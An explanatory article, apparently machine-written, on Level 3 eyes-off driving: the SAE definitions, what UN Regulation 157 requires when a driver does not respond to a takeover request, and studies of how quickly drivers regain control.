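# Eyes-off driving with a human as fallback: what the car does when nobody takes over, and whether the design can be made safe

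## What is eyes-off driving with human fallback, and what is a minimal risk condition?

In eyes-off driving, the car steers, brakes, accelerates and watches the traffic by itself. The person in the driver's seat may read or type, but must take over when the system reaches the limit of what it can handle and gives an alert. Engineers call this arrangement Level 3, or conditional driving automation, and the person is its fallback. If the person does not take over, the car usually brings itself to a stop. This stopped state is called a minimal risk condition.

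As of late 2026, regulators are writing rules for what such a car should do on its own. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported the approval in June of the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* describes a Chinese standard, in force from July 2027, that covers "minimum-risk strategies" for Level 3 and Level 4 cars. Carmakers disagree on whether the design is worth building. Ford, General Motors and Honda are planning eyes-off systems, while Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis have pulled back, according to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE.

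### Who drives, who watches, who steps in

The vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016 and published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving anywhere a person could drive). Eyes-off driving with a human as fallback is Level 3, and three questions distinguish it from Levels 2 and 4.

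| | Level 2 | Level 3 (eyes-off) | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives? | The person, while the system steers and controls speed | The system | The system |
| Who watches the road? | The person | The system | The system |
| Who acts when the system cannot go on? | The person | The person, usually after an alert | The system |

A Level 2 system can keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but it cannot recognise some objects and events, so the driver has to supervise it constantly. TimesLIVE reported that almost all assisted-driving systems on the market in early 2026 were Level 2, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

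At Level 3 the user no longer has to supervise the driving, but has the lesser duty of being receptive. SAE International compares this to the way people notice a fire alarm when it rings, even though they weren't watching it beforehand. The user must also respond to faults they can feel through the seat and the steering, such as a burst tyre or a broken suspension part, whether or not the system gives an alert.

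At Level 4 the person is a passenger. A Level 4 motorway system may still sound an alert near the end of the motorway, because a person has to drive the rest of the trip. If the passenger sleeps through the alert, the system handles the situation without help.

Six carmakers drew much the same line on engineering grounds in a joint project that began in 2013. Tellis presented the results in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, including a comparison of what the sensors must do at each level. The requirements for Level 3 match those for Levels 4 and 5, except that a Level 3 car does not have to find a safe place to stop when it is about to leave the conditions it can handle. Tellis also reported that the interface for bringing back a driver who has stopped watching the road "requires invention".

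### The driving task and its limits

The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment. SAE International lists six parts: steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Choosing the destination and route is not part of the task. An automated driving system, in the strict sense that covers Levels 3 to 5, performs the whole task while it is on.

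A Level 3 or 4 system drives only within its operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for. These can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and the state of the lane markings. One example in J3016 is a system that works only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction work.

The boundary of the domain is less exact than the definition suggests, so the system has to determine when a change in the road amounts to leaving it. SAE International describes a Level 3 car that needs visible lane lines and comes to a short stretch where they have faded. The system keeps driving by using its digital map and following the car ahead. It issues a takeover request only later, when the lines disappear for longer. A system that misjudges such a change will alert its user late or not at all.

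The takeover request (a "request to intervene" in J3016, a "transition demand" in UN rules) is the alert for the Level 3 user to take over driving. The system keeps driving after it gives the alert, for "at least several seconds" according to SAE International. The UN rules give specific figures.

The fallback is what the user or the system then does. It is a separate ability from driving, so a system may be able to drive but unable to perform the fallback. A person who takes over a working car can keep driving. But a system performs the fallback because it has a fault or has met conditions it cannot handle, so it ends by stopping the car.

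### A car, a motorway and some roadworks

A driver is answering email while a Level 3 system drives the car at 130 km/h on a motorway. A road crew has closed a lane and set out cones since the car's map was last updated, and the system's operational design domain excludes roadworks.

The car is travelling at 36 metres per second when its sensors pick up the first signs and cones. The system determines that it is about to leave its domain and issues a takeover request. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on the regulation of automated driving, told Reuters in a report carried by TimesLIVE that a Level 3 system has to keep driving for at least six seconds at this point, and probably much longer. In six seconds the car covers 217 metres, and in that time the driver puts the laptop aside, looks up, works out what the cones mean and takes the wheel. The driver then steers through the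 narrowed lanes, so the fallback has worked without the car stopping.

If the driver of the same car on the same road is asleep, the request to take over sounds and nobody responds. J3016 still defines the sleeper as the fallback user, because its levels describe the role the design gives a person, whatever that person is doing. SAE International discusses this case and remarks that the user has "improperly fallen asleep". That settles how to classify the system, but the car still has to deal with the cones 200 metres ahead.

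### How the car stops, and what to call it

In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car brings itself to a stop by braking, and perhaps by changing lanes and pulling onto the shoulder. The minimal risk condition is the state in which the manoeuvre ends. SAE International defines the condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue, but it does not define the manoeuvre. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, describes the condition as the state the car reaches after the manoeuvre.

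The best way to stop depends on the fault and the location. For a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault, BSI suggests moving to the hard shoulder, slowing gently and switching on the hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might do better to stop immediately. Either result counts as a minimal risk condition, but "minimal" is relative to the other options, so the stopped vehicle may still be unsafe.

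To minimise a risk, a system needs some estimate of it. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a car which stops without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end up in a minimal risk condition.

J3016 uses the term "failure mitigation strategy" for a stop that is not part of the fallback. The strategy is a vehicle function, separate from the automated driving system, that brings the car to a controlled stop along its present path. It is the last resort when something, such as the loss of main and then backup power, has disabled the automated system so that it can no longer steer the car to a better place.

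But the same term also covers a Level 3 user who keeps ignoring a takeover request. In SAE International's example, a system designed for traffic jams leaves its domain when the traffic clears, the user does not respond, and the vehicle stops in its lane with the hazard lights on. By SAE's definition, then, the car with the sleeping driver has not reached a minimal risk condition if it stops among the cones. BSI would say that it has, because it lists a driver's failure to respond among the ordinary reasons for a minimal risk condition.

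BSI's usage seems more helpful. A car whose driver is asleep usually has working sensors, brakes and steering, so it can in principle look for a shoulder to stop on, which a car whose computer has failed cannot do. Using one term for both cases hides the difference that matters most to the people inside, so "failure mitigation" is better kept for the disabled system.

### What Level 4 must do and Level 3 may leave to a person

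The problem of the sleeping driver comes from the distinction J3016 makes between Level 3 and Levels 4 and 5. At Levels 4 and 5, SAE International writes, the system "must be capable of performing the DDT fallback and achieving a minimal risk condition" (DDT is the dynamic driving task). A Level 3 system may be able to stop itself in some circumstances, such as when there is a clear shoulder beside it, but there is no guarantee that it can reach a minimal risk condition unaided everywhere in its operational design domain.

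Level 3 and Level 4 systems also differ in when they may switch themselves off. A Level 4 system disengages only once it has reached a minimal risk condition or a driver is driving. A Level 3 system disengages "an appropriate time" after its takeover request, and that wording does not require anyone to have taken the wheel first.

In the running example, a Level 4 car with a sleeping occupant has to stop itself, on the shoulder if one is within reach and otherwise in its lane. Both count as minimal risk conditions, since J3016 accepts a stop in the current travel path at Level 4. A Level 3 car may do the same if its maker designed it to, but Level 3 does not require this ability.

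A system that can stop unaided most of the time is still Level 3. The levels are mutually exclusive, and SAE International rules out calling such a system a "partial" Level 4 or giving it a fractional level. As a result, Level 3 covers cars that differ greatly in what they do when nobody takes over.

J3016 is a classification system, not a safety rule. It imposes no requirements, and its "must" means only that a system without the ability is not Level 4. The maker assigns the level according to what it intended the system to do, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify the level. SAE also objects to calling a feature unsafe merely because it relies on a person for the fallback. That is fair as a point about classification, but the level alone gives a buyer or a regulator no assurance about what happens when the person is asleep.

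SAE International revised its standard in September 2026, and the division between Levels 3 and 4 appears to have survived. The revised edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has new one-line descriptions of the levels, with a warning that they are not the definitions. They describe human driving as "needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction" at Level 3 and "not needed to mitigate risk" at Level 4.

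### Three ways to have no human available

The most familiar case is a driver who does not respond to the request to take over. The driver may be asleep, ill or too absorbed in email, but for the first few seconds the car can detect little difference between these, because in each case nobody has touched the wheel or the pedals.

In the second case, the driver's seat is empty, as it normally is in a robotaxi or a driverless delivery van. The 2021 edition of J3016 allows this at Level 3 as well as Level 4, but a Level 3 car must then have a remote fallback user who can receive takeover requests, notice evident faults and drive the car over a wireless link. SAE International classifies any system that relies on such a person for the fallback, even occasionally, as Level 3.

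In the third case, the link to the remote staff is down. Remote staff can help a car in two ways, both of which need a connection. In remote assistance, they give the system information or advice, and the system keeps driving. For example, if a car stops for a large object in its lane, a remote worker might see through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the system to proceed. In remote driving, the worker steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

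Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it in among the cones. Halfway through, the link degrades. The operator can no longer control the car properly, and the automated system cannot carry out a proper minimal risk manoeuvre because it is already outside the conditions its maker designed it for. They call this an undefined state. The car might hit a road worker, or it might brake as hard as it can and be hit from behind by a following car.

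The motorway car with the sleeping driver is in a better position because it still has a few seconds, and a couple of hundred metres, of road ahead that its system can handle. The car on the failed link had no such road left once it drove in among the cones.

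## What happens between the takeover request and the moment the car stops?

SAE International's definition of Level 3 lets carmakers decide whether a car can stop itself when the driver is asleep. Where UN vehicle rules apply, however, a motorway system must be able to stop the car unaided to be approved. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets this requirement and specifies what the car must do from the first warning until it stops. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records.

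The regulation covers "automated lane keeping systems", which steer and control speed for long periods without input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which mostly means motorways. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues point out in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that the regulation does not itself ban driving at night, in rain, in tunnels or through roadworks. Each maker decides on any further limits and must state them, and the car must request a takeover or stop when conditions exceed them.

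If the driver never responds, the ordinary sequence runs as follows.

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Displays the request with a sound, a vibration or both, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
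| About 14 s (from 60 km/h) to 19 s (from 130 km/h) | Comes to a standstill, if it holds its speed for 10 s and then brakes at 4 m/s² |
| Afterwards | Switches automated driving off, keeps the hazard lights on and stays where it is |

### Checking on the driver

The system will not switch on unless the driver is in the seat, belted and available to drive, and it has to keep checking all three. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the belt, the car issues a takeover request.

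Whether the driver is available to take over is harder to measure than whether the driver is present. The United Nations rules require at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, open eyes, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or the use of a control reserved for the driver. Without them, the car gives a distinctive warning, and if the driver does nothing for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

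None of these signs requires the driver to look at the road. A driver typing an email on a laptop blinks and moves, and so counts as available. The check can show that the driver is probably awake, but it does not measure how long the driver will need to put the laptop away and start driving.

The permitted delays can also add up to 55 seconds. If a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after the system has registered both signs that the driver is available, the car may continue for 30 seconds before it classes the driver as unavailable. It may then warn for another 15 seconds and wait 10 more after the takeover request before it begins to stop. By then it has travelled about 2 km while the driver was asleep.

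A carmaker can choose shorter intervals, and a camera that checks for closed eyes should detect a sleeping driver much sooner. On a clear road the delay does little harm, because the system is still driving. The risk is that the system reaches one of its limits during the first 30 seconds, when it may still class the sleeping driver as available.

### What triggers a request

A planned event is a limit the system has in its data beforehand, such as the exit where the driver will leave the motorway. The car must request a takeover early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds.

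An unplanned event is one that the system could not have located in advance, although its designers expect such events to happen. The United Nations gives roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry as examples. The car must issue the request as soon as it detects the event, however close the event is. The cones in the running example are an unplanned event.

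If a fault such as a failed sensor leaves the system unable to meet the regulation's requirements, the car must also issue a takeover request immediately. It must then keep driving through the warning period and, if the driver doesn't take over, bring itself to a stop. At 130 km/h, the warning period and the stop together take about 19 seconds, so the remaining sensors, computers, brakes and steering have to work for at least that long. Engineers call equipment that keeps working after a fault "fail-operational".

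After a severe failure, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds. Such failures include a failed control computer, a loss of power, a brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The maker must declare in advance which faults it will treat this way. The regulation allows for the possibility that a car in this state cannot meet all the other requirements, but the system must still aim to make a safe handover possible.

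### Ten seconds of warning

The request must include a picture of hands on a steering wheel, along with a sound, a vibration or both. The car also stops whatever the driver was watching or doing on its built-in screens. That rule does not cover phones or laptops, so a driver reading email on one may still have it open.

Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, such as a brief jab of the brakes. The system keeps driving throughout. It may slow down for safety, but it may stop the car only if the situation requires it, for example because of an obstacle ahead. If it does stop during this period, it must switch on the hazard lights within five seconds.

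In the United Nations text, ten seconds is a minimum wait for the car, though it is often read as a deadline for the driver. If the driver does not respond, the manoeuvre must start "earliest 10 s after the start" of the request, and the clause gives no latest time. A car that warns its driver long before an exit can therefore wait much longer than ten seconds before it starts to brake.

### What counts as taking over

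Before the manoeuvre begins, the driver can end the takeover request only by switching the system off. The simplest way is to take hold of the steering wheel while paying attention to the road, and the system has to confirm both. It can count drivers as attentive if they look mainly at the road ahead, glance at the mirrors, or move their heads mainly towards the driving task.

A driver can also take over by turning the wheel firmly enough, by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or by using a dedicated off control. The maker has to guard this control against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system switches off.

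If the driver presses the brake without holding the wheel, the car slows down, but the system does not treat this as a takeover. It keeps steering and continues the takeover request. This seems sensible, because a startled driver may brake before reaching for the wheel, which would otherwise leave the car unsteered at motorway speed.

A confused driver can make a valid takeover. Someone who has just looked up may pass the attention check without having understood why the request came. Steering firmly enough also switches the system off without a separate check that the driver is attentive, although the force and duration needed must vary with the signs of attention.

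After the driver takes over, the United Nations rules bar the car from automatically switching to a lower level of assistance that keeps it in its lane or controls its speed. The driver resumes all of the driving at once, except that some steering support may fade out gradually. Emergency braking and stability control stay on.

### The stop

If nobody has taken over, the car begins the minimal risk manoeuvre. It should aim to brake firmly but under control, at no more than 4 m/s² (about 0.4 g). It may brake harder for a moment to rouse the driver, or for longer after a severe failure. The regulation classes any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

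The hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre starts. The rules do not require them during the ten seconds before that if the car is still moving, even if it has begun to slow, so its brake lights may be the only warning for following drivers.

The car must stop where it can reduce risk the most in the circumstances. This may be the hard shoulder or the lane the car is already in. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing.

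After the stop, the system switches itself off and the car does not move again without manual input. The driver may wake up and drive away by hand, but under the United Nations text of 2023 the system can be used again only after the engine is restarted. This is a weak safeguard against a driver who has just slept through ten seconds of alarms, because restarting the car shows only that the driver is awake enough to press a button. The usual availability checks then apply.

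An onboard recorder logs the reason for the request, how the driver switched the system off, and the start of any minimal risk manoeuvre. Each time stamp is accurate to within one second, so two entries marked ten seconds apart could represent events eight to twelve seconds apart, which is coarse for a sequence in which the important points are at four and ten seconds.

### From 60 to 130 km/h

The original version of *UN Regulation No 157* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) limited the car to 60 km/h, a speed suited to traffic jams. It required the sensors to detect other road users at least 46 metres ahead and did not let the car cross a lane marking, even while swerving to avoid a crash.

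In June 2022, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted an amendment that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes, according to the web index of vehicle regulations GlobalAutoRegs (*UN R157*, 2022). The amendment came into force in January 2023. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, and faster systems also need a longer detection range.

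Under the lane-change rules, the sensors must also cover at least nine metres to the side and the traffic coming up behind. The car normally has to wait three seconds after the manoeuvre starts before it starts to change lanes, and it must replace the hazard lights with the indicator while it moves across.

The United Nations rules also let the car change lanes with less room during a minimal risk manoeuvre than in ordinary driving. In a normal lane change, the car should not make an approaching vehicle brake at more than 3.0 m/s², or leave a gap shorter than the distance it covers in one second. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, these limits become 3.7 m/s² and, when the car moves towards a slower lane or the shoulder, half a second. At 90 km/h, half a second is 12.5 metres. The rule-makers evidently judged it better to inconvenience one driver behind briefly than to leave a stationary car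 in the way of many.

Only systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes, and even that ability does not guarantee that the car will leave its lane before stopping. The car may change lanes only if doing so reduces the risk in the traffic around it. If the next lane is full, a car approved for 130 km/h can still stop in its own lane.

Later amendments have been narrower. The fourth supplement was due to take effect on 11 January 2026, according to the Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport's *Supplemento 4 alla Serie 01 di Emendamenti al Regolamento 157* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises its contents as new terminology for the system's status after an engine start and restrictions on ordinary lane changes. A fifth supplement, which went forward for a vote in June 2026, would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the UN's newer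 regulation on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

### How far the car travels before it stops

The distance the car travels before stopping depends heavily on its speed. If it holds a speed of *v* metres per second through the ten-second warning, it travels 10*v* metres before it starts to brake. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² then takes another *v*²/8 metres.

The comparison uses the top speeds of two production systems and the legal maximum of 130 km/h. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked up to 60 km/h and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot up to 95 km/h, according to DonanımHaber's *Mercedes’in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*, a Turkish report on both companies' retreat from Level 3.

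| | 60 km/h | 95 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in 10 s of warning | 167 m | 264 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 87 m | 163 m |
| Braking time | 4.2 s | 6.6 s | 9.0 s |
| Total distance from request to standstill | 201 m | 351 m | 524 m |
| Minimum detection range required | 46 m | 83 m | 150 m |
| Time to cover that range at constant speed | 2.8 s | 3.1 s | 4.2 s |

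The total distance more than doubles between 60 and 130 km/h, and the car covers most of it during the warning period. Permission to slow down during the warning is therefore useful. If a car travelling at 130 km/h starts slowing at 2 m/s² when it issues the request, it covers 261 metres in the ten seconds instead of 361 and is then doing 58 km/h. It needs another 32 metres to stop, for a total of about 294 metres. The drawback is that the car ends up at less than half the speed of the surrounding traffic, and hazard lights are not required until the ten seconds are over.

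Neither production system approached the legal maximum speed. The American version of Drive Pilot worked only at speeds up to 40 mph (64 km/h), in clear daylight, on certain motorways in California and Nevada, Jacobs reported in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. BMW has since left its system off the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, although development continues, according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*.

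### What the sensors can cover

The detection range in the table is the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target, with an allowance for wear over the car's life. The maker declares the figure, and the testing body must verify it. The United Nations requires at least 46 metres for a system with a top speed of 60 km/h and at least 150 metres for a top speed of 130 km/h. The 83 metres for 95 km/h comes from the regulation's rule for speeds between the listed values.

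These minimums are based on braking at 5 m/s² for an obstacle. From 130 km/h, such a stop takes 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres, or about half a second, for the system to react. The minimums do not include ten seconds for a person to respond. To detect an object ten seconds ahead at that speed, the sensors would need a range of 361 metres. For the car to complete the whole sequence of warning and gentle braking before reaching the object, they would need 524 metres, three and a half times the minimum. Even a car with twice the required range would detect the object only 8.3 seconds ahead.

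The minimum sensor range of 150 metres is slightly too short for a gentle stop from 130 km/h, even without a warning first. Braking at 4 m/s², the limit the car aims for in a minimal risk manoeuvre, takes 163 metres. A car that only just meets the range requirement would have to brake harder than that.

The system therefore has to handle anything that first appears within those ten seconds, whether or not the driver is awake. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any operating speed, and to keep handling traffic while the request is active.

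A car that cuts in can leave too little time to ask a person for help. Under the United Nations formula, the system must avoid a collision if more than about 1.5 seconds remain before impact. That figure applies when the other car is travelling steadily at 50 km/h less than the automated car and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

The requirements have gaps. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it, but above that it needs only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The regulation also acknowledges that a system may be unable to fully avoid collisions in situations the regulation does not specify, where the standard is what a competent and careful human driver could do. An object that the sensors fail to recognise triggers neither braking nor a takeover request.

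### Limits on the map and limits without warning

In the running example, the car is travelling at 130 km/h when it detects the cones about 200 metres ahead. If it keeps its speed while waiting for the driver, it reaches them after 5.5 seconds, which is 4.5 seconds before the minimal risk manoeuvre would normally begin.

If the cones block its lane, the car has to stop for them regardless of the ten-second rule. If it brakes immediately, it can stop in time at 3.3 m/s². If it first gives the driver two seconds to respond, it has 128 metres left and needs 5.1 m/s², which is an emergency manoeuvre under the regulation. The safest response is probably to start braking when the car issues the request, and to let an alert driver take over while it is slowing.

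The right response is less clear if the cones only narrow the lane, since the car's path is open but roadworks are outside the system's operational design domain. The United Nations rules forbid stopping during the warning "unless required by the situation". That wording probably allows the car to stop short of the cones, but it leaves a lot to the maker's judgement. A car that drives on for the full ten seconds enters the roadworks without a prepared driver or a system designed for them.

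The car can avoid this problem when the limit is on the map, as a motorway exit is, because the location is known in advance. At 130 km/h, the system must issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit to hold its speed for ten seconds before braking, but it could also issue it a minute ahead, at about 2.2 km. The sensors' range then limits only how the car deals with traffic along the way.

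Live data can turn some unplanned events into planned ones. The regulation lists roadworks as unplanned, but the car can know about a closure in advance if the road authority has already sent it the information. The driver in the example could then have had a minute's notice of the cones, the same as for an exit. Live data might give the same notice of some bad weather, but it would not help with a load that has just fallen from a lorry or a sensor that fails without warning.

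## How quickly and how well do people take over?

The UN rules give a driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts to stop itself. In experiments, people usually take the controls in about three seconds, but they need longer to work out what is happening on the road and to steer as well as usual. Researchers have measured these longer times less often.

### From first touch to steady steering

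*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from the takeover request, or from the dangerous event if the car gave no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, which reflects differences between the tests as much as differences between drivers. Many tests gave drivers a few seconds to avoid a crash, and at least one gave them a minute.

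How soon a driver understands the scene is harder to measure, so researchers often record where the driver looks. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) reports a study that did this with 30 Volvo employees on a public road in Gothenburg. The car seemed to drive itself, but a second driver operated it from the back seat with hidden controls, a setup called a Wizard of Oz study. Each participant received four takeover requests and had six seconds to press two buttons on the steering wheel.

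At the moment of the takeover request, 37% of the participants' gaze was on the road ahead. One second later only 8% was, because most had looked down at the instrument display to read the message. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary manual driving, roughly 71%, and by then they had been driving for at least nine seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that drivers may take control before they are aware of a threat.

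Where drivers look is an imperfect measure of what they understand. A driver can stare at a road without taking in what is on it, or grasp an empty road at a glance. The 15-second figure is therefore a rough guide to when drivers behave normally again, and some will understand the scene earlier or later than that.

Steering takes even longer to settle. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, tested this in a driving simulator, where the automation switched off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. At 70 mph (113 km/h), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their lane position, according to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project. *Other activities during conditional automation*, by the British transport laboratory TRL, says drivers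 may drift across the lane markings in the first few seconds after taking over.

| What has recovered | Time after the request | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First braking, steering or button press (average, Zhang and colleagues) | 2.7 s | 98 m |
| Normal attention to the road (Pipkorn and colleagues) | about 15 s | 542 m |
| Stable steering (Merat and colleagues, as reported by Venturer) | 35–40 s | 1.3–1.4 km |

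The gaps between the three rows are large, although the rows come from different people in different vehicles and the distances are only the times converted at the legal maximum speed. The ten-second wait in the UN rules is long enough for the average driver to do what the first row describes, but too short for what the other two describe. Because those rules return all of the driving to the person at once, someone who takes over after three seconds may drive for half a minute before steering normally.

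### Five seconds of warning or seven

In an early experiment on drivers who have to act in this period, *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. They told the participants that the system was flawless and gave them a visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved away and revealed a crash blocking the lane. The takeover request sounded at the same moment, either five or seven seconds before the car would hit the wreck. A separate group drove the same route by hand, with no warning.

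| | 5 s of warning | 7 s of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first braking | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Average time to first deliberate steering | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The acceleration figures combine braking and swerving. People taking over from automation braked and swerved two to three times as hard as those who had been driving all along. Few looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was always empty, but Gold and colleagues judged that a car in the blind spot would have made a collision likely. Two of the drivers given five seconds to take over swerved onto the hard shoulder.

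The drivers reacted sooner when they had less warning, so a short takeover time can be a sign of danger. Ranking warnings or cars by takeover time alone would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the studies they combined, and caution that their results cannot be used to determine how much warning is safe.

The experiment is weaker evidence that two more seconds help, because the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant and the analysis covered only 28 people in those groups and 13 who drove by hand. But it shows fairly clearly that seven seconds did not make up for having looked away.

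Seven seconds has become a common estimate of how long a driver needs to take over. In *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a review from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter note that earlier studies suggested about that long may be enough to do so safely. They think ten seconds is often enough after an undemanding activity, but that a sudden obstacle or an absorbing task may require more. In their view, researchers haven't agreed on a safe figure because the time needed depends on the road, the driver and what the driver was doing.

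### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

Most of the early experiments staged emergencies. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, looked at routine handovers instead, such as those before a motorway exit. Their 26 participants either watched the system or read a newspaper, with no pressure to hurry. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more.

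A car at 130 km/h covers 69 metres in 1.9 seconds and 928 metres in 25.7 seconds. A system designed for the average driver makes no provision for a driver who needs the longer time to respond. According to the university's account, Stanton advised accommodating "the full range of response times" instead of the mean or median.

Quick drivers cannot make up for slow ones. Suppose cars of one model issue a million takeover requests a year, and drivers answer 99.9% of them within ten seconds. The average response may take only three seconds, but 1,000 requests a year would still be unanswered at ten seconds, when the car is ready to begin stopping. Halving the average by making the quick drivers quicker would not reduce that number.

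Small experiments provide very little information about a rate like that. If all 26 people in a study take over in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in nine, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one driver in 1,000 fails, researchers would need about 3,000 drivers without a single failure, which is two-thirds of the total number of participants in the 129 studies.

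The share of drivers who have not taken over at ten seconds also depends on how long they think they have. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Politis and colleagues (2018) in which the car counted down from 60 seconds. Drivers took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal curve, which has the long tail of slow responses typical of human response times, about 90% of drivers had not taken over after ten seconds.

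The same calculation for Gold's seven-second group, using the time to first deliberate steering, gives roughly one in 800. That figure is little better than a guess, because it extrapolates a curve from 13 people well beyond their observed times. Even so, the contrast suggests that most of the drivers with a minute to spare could have acted sooner but saw no reason to. Zhang and colleagues interpret their own data similarly, distinguishing what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do. When there is time, people check the mirrors and adjust the seat first.

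A driver who takes over slowly before a motorway exit may just be taking care. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the typical extra delay at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds when drivers are under no time pressure. The danger comes from drivers who would be slow even in an emergency, and experiments without time pressure cannot identify them.

### Phones, laptops and sleep

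Holding a device delays a takeover more than looking at a screen does. When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. One likely reason is that moving the arms from a device to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request.

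Across the studies, drivers using a handheld device took 3.61 seconds on average to take over. Suppose the driver answering email on a laptop is no slower, and the car is travelling at 130 km/h when it detects cones 200 metres ahead. If it holds its speed, it travels 130 metres before the driver's first input. Stopping in the remaining 70 metres would require a deceleration of 9.3 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres on a dry road. An average driver would therefore reach the controls before the cones but have almost no room to use them, which is another reason for the car to slow down as soon as it issues the request.

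People who take over quickly may not be ready to drive. *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*, a study by Britain's Department for Transport (DfT), examined which activities are compatible with the ten-second takeover period. Phone users took back control faster than others but often kept using the phone as they started to drive, according to IOTA's *DfT concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems*. They "may not have fully understood the driving actions required".

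This can be reconciled with the finding that handheld devices slow people down if phone users respond with one hand and keep the phone in the other, which nobody can easily do with a laptop. Phone users would then respond at the wheel a second sooner, but the phone would delay their attention to the road by much more than a second. In the earlier studies that DfT cites, people needed 3 to 20 seconds to regain enough awareness, with complex scenes taking longest.

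There is much less evidence on drowsy drivers. Drivers who closed their eyes before the request took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than those who stayed alert and did nothing else, but Zhang and colleagues based this estimate on at most five studies. They could not include drowsiness itself as a factor because so many experimenters had not recorded it.

Closed eyes are also a poor stand-in for sleep. A volunteer who shuts them in a simulator is usually awake and waiting for an alarm. A sleeper has to wake up, remember being in a car and find the controls, and people can be slow and confused for some minutes after waking. Adding 1.19 seconds to the average takeover time would seriously understate the delay. It seems prudent to assume that a driver who is asleep when the request sounds will not be fit to drive ten seconds later, even if the alarm wakes them.

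Drivers will sleep at the wheel on real roads. Hua and colleagues list sleeping among the misuses that researchers have documented, along with leaving the driver's seat and driving under the influence.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

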